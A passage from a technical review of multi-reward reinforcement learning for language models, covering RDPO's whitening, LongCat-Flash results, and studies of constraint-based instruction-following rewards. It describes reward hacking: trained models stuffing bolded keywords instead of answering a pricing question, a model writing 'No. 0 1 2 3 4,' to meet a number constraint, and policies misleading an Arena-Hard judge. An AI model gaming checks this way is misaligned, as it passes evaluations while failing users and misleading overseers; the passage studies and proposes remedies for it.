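RDPO's second step, Mahalanobis whitening, removes the correlations between rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the covariance matrix of each task's rewards and multiplies the vector of rewards by the inverse square root of that matrix. RDPO then sums the transformed rewards and normalises the result across the batch to get the advantage.

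With two rewards of equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the whole operation reduces to

total = (first reward + second reward) / √(1 + ρ)

The divisor is the same for every response, so whitening can't change which response scores highest. It only changes how strongly the task affects the policy compared with other tasks. A correlation of 0.5 makes the advantages 18% smaller, and one of −0.5 makes them 41% larger. Three of LongCat-Flash's four tasks have two rewards, so whitening probably mostly changes the weights of those tasks.

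With the three rewards for writing, whitening can change the ranking of responses. Suppose the rubric and reward-model scores have a correlation of 0.8 and neither is correlated with length. Whitening then gives the first two a weight of about 0.75 each and length a weight of 1. A story that is 1 point above average on both quality measures but 1.8 below average on length has a total of +0.2 before whitening and −0.31 after it, so it moves from above an average story to below one.

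Two rewards may agree because they share a bias towards padded stories, or because they both give good stories high scores, in which case their agreement is a reason to trust them. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and whitening reduces the weight of the agreement in both cases.

Bai and colleagues also show that RDPO scores higher than GDPO on a measure they call effective information efficiency. For two rewards with correlation ρ, part of this measure is 1 / (1 + |ρ|), so removing the correlation raises that part by definition. Only the trained policy's performance can show whether the method helps.

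### Results for LongCat-Flash

The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with versions trained on the raw sum of the rewards (GRPO) and with RDPO.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench (guidelines) | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
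| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

RDPO's largest gains are on the writing and Arena-Hard tests, and the Meta and Yale study showed that policies can mislead Arena-Hard's judge. On IFEval, which a program scores, RDPO's lead over GRPO is less than 1 point. In maths, science and code, RDPO helps mainly by avoiding some of the small losses that occur under GRPO.

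Meituan first tested the method on a smaller model from the same family. It also tested GDPO and versions of RDPO with only one of its two steps in these experiments.

| Method | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 82.9 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 83.5 |
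| GDPO with the new normalisation | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 85.4 |
| GDPO with whitening | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 84.2 |
| RDPO (both) | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 85.4 |

Each step raised the IFEval score by about 3 points, and together they raised it by 5. But the creative writing score fell under every method, and it fell most under RDPO, the best method on IFEval. Each step alone lowered it less than GDPO did, while the combination lowered it more. Bai and colleagues don't explain this decline, or why the creative writing score rose by 18 points in the large run.

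The large run doesn't include GDPO, so it doesn't measure how much RDPO adds to ordinary standardising at that scale. Neither set of experiments removes the gates, so their contribution is unknown. The report also doesn't say whether the runs it compares had the same number of steps.

### When the policy exploits the rule

In the opening example, the program was right and the reward model overrated wrong answers. A program can also overrate a bad response that the reward model scores correctly. For example, a program can check whether a response contains a keyword five times, but not whether the response answers the user's question.

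Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with up to six such constraints, using only the constraint checks as the reward. One prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with constraints requiring at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. Repeating the keywords in bold enough times satisfies every constraint, and the trained model did this without ever mentioning flowers or prices.

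To discourage such responses, they added a reward model. A response that earns any credit for its constraints gets a bonus of 1 if its reward-model score is above 7, which is about average, and loses 0.5 otherwise. A response with no credit gets no bonus or penalty. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a response that satisfies it therefore gets 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a response that fails the constraint gets 0.

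The threshold also limits exploitation of the reward model, because raising a score from 8 to 20 does not increase the policy's reward. But a list of keywords still gets 0.5, so training will favour it if every other response in the group breaks the constraint.

The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 |
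|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model prevented most of the loss in chat quality but reduced the gain on IFEval by more than half and the gain on IFBench by three-quarters. The combined run had 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, while the usual constraint-only run had about 2,000 steps with 16. Less training may explain some of the difference.

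*VerIF* (2025) describes a reward that uses code for hard constraints, such as length, and a reasoning model for soft ones, which a program can't check. This covers more of what the user specified than code alone, but a reward based on constraints still needs another check that the response answers the request.

### The same failure under matched conditions

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated the constraint-only training on five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol scored quality by how well each response answered the request without the constraint.

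Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model had learned to satisfy the constraint. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training, so the drop didn't come only from meeting a difficult constraint.

Released models show similar behaviour. When Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That response scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its response to the same request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The training included other tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the constraint reward was responsible.

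Their remedy, CALIF, needs no reward model. It assumes that a good response must satisfy the constraint and also be a plausible answer to the request alone. The constraint check covers only the first condition. For the second, the frozen reference model can calculate the response's average log-probability per token given the request without the constraint. A list of keywords, for example, would be very improbable as an answer to a question about flower prices.

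Simply adding a bonus for probable text created a new loophole, because repetitive text is also highly probable. CALIF therefore sets two limits for each prompt, using the reference model's responses with and without the constraint. A response between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit gets only the constraint reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B.

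| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and unlimited probability bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and CALIF's limited bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger KL penalty didn't achieve the same balance. When it was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the model satisfied only 23.0% of the constraints.

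Yoon and colleagues trained the constraint-only and CALIF versions with the same settings, so the added reward accounts for the difference. Across the five configurations, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 but gained less than half as much on IFBench as constraint-only training. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, whose rubrics cover answer quality as well as constraints, CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores, while constraint-only training improved only 14. Much of the constraint-only gain on IFBench was therefore not an improvement in following instructions.

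They also tested a judge in place of the probability bonus, much as Pyatkin and colleagues had used a reward model. Training Tülu 3 8B with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 versus 5.23), but the model satisfied fewer constraints (26.9% versus 29.8%). The judge used in training had the same instructions as the later evaluator, which gave it an advantage on quality.

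### Adding one reward at a time

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the clearest evidence on what each part of a mixture contributes. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another model writes programs to check any explicit constraints. During training, a judge applies the rubric and separately gives the response an overall mark, the global score. All three scores run from 0 to 1:

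reward = (rubric + code + α × global) / (2 + α)

If a prompt has no checkable constraints, the code term disappears and the divisor becomes 1 + α. The weight α falls steadily during training, so the overall mark matters most at the start.

Failing the constraint check does not cancel the other rewards. With α at 1, a response that breaks every checkable constraint but scores 0.9 on the other two measures gets 0.60, while one that satisfies every constraint but scores 0.4 on the rubric and 0.3 on the overall measure gets 0.57. A user may well prefer a good essay slightly over the word limit to a bad one within it, but this would be a poor rule for a maths answer.

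Weng and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times. They changed only the reward between runs and kept the prompts, number of rollouts, optimisation settings and training budget fixed.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
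| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The programs added 3.5 points on IFEval and 2.0 on IFBench, without harming writing. Unlike Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint-only reward, this reward also scored how well the response did its main task. The global score added at most 1 point to any benchmark once the rubric was in use.

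The Skywork reward model did almost as well as the full mixture on writing but slightly lowered the IFEval score. This comparison is less controlled, because Skywork has 8 billion parameters, while the other rewards relied on a 35-billion-parameter judge and rubrics from GPT-5. The rewards also require different amounts of scoring work under the same training budget, since a rubric needs a verdict on every criterion.

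Choosing between these rewards by their accuracy on existing responses would have meant picking the worse one for training. The global score alone identified the better response more often than the rubric alone, scoring 80.0 against 77.0 on RewardBench 2. But a policy trained on the global score alone scored 53.2 on WritingBench, compared with 57.9 for the policy trained on the rubric.

### One model as policy and judge

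Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, use several kinds of reward in one run but don't add them together for a single response. As with Kimi K2, the model learns from answer checks on maths and code, and from the scores it gives its own responses to open-ended prompts. It also learns to judge, with a reward for ranking responses in the same order as the preference labels.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 41.6 to 44.8. Training with a separate generative reward model raised it to 42.2, while training with an ordinary reward model lowered it to 36.4, even though programs scored the maths and code in all three runs. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the runs used the same amount of computing power. The URPO policy also trained directly on preference data, while the others were exposed to it only through their reward models, so the runs differed in training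 data as well as method.

The experiment is also relevant to Kimi K2's claim that practice on checkable tasks produces a better judge. A model trained on preference data, maths and code scored 85.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a judge trained on preference data alone. Replacing the maths and code with open-ended prompts gave a score of 84.7, so most of the improvement didn't require checkable tasks. The version trained with maths and code also wasn't the best at writing responses. It had no training on open-ended prompts and scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval.
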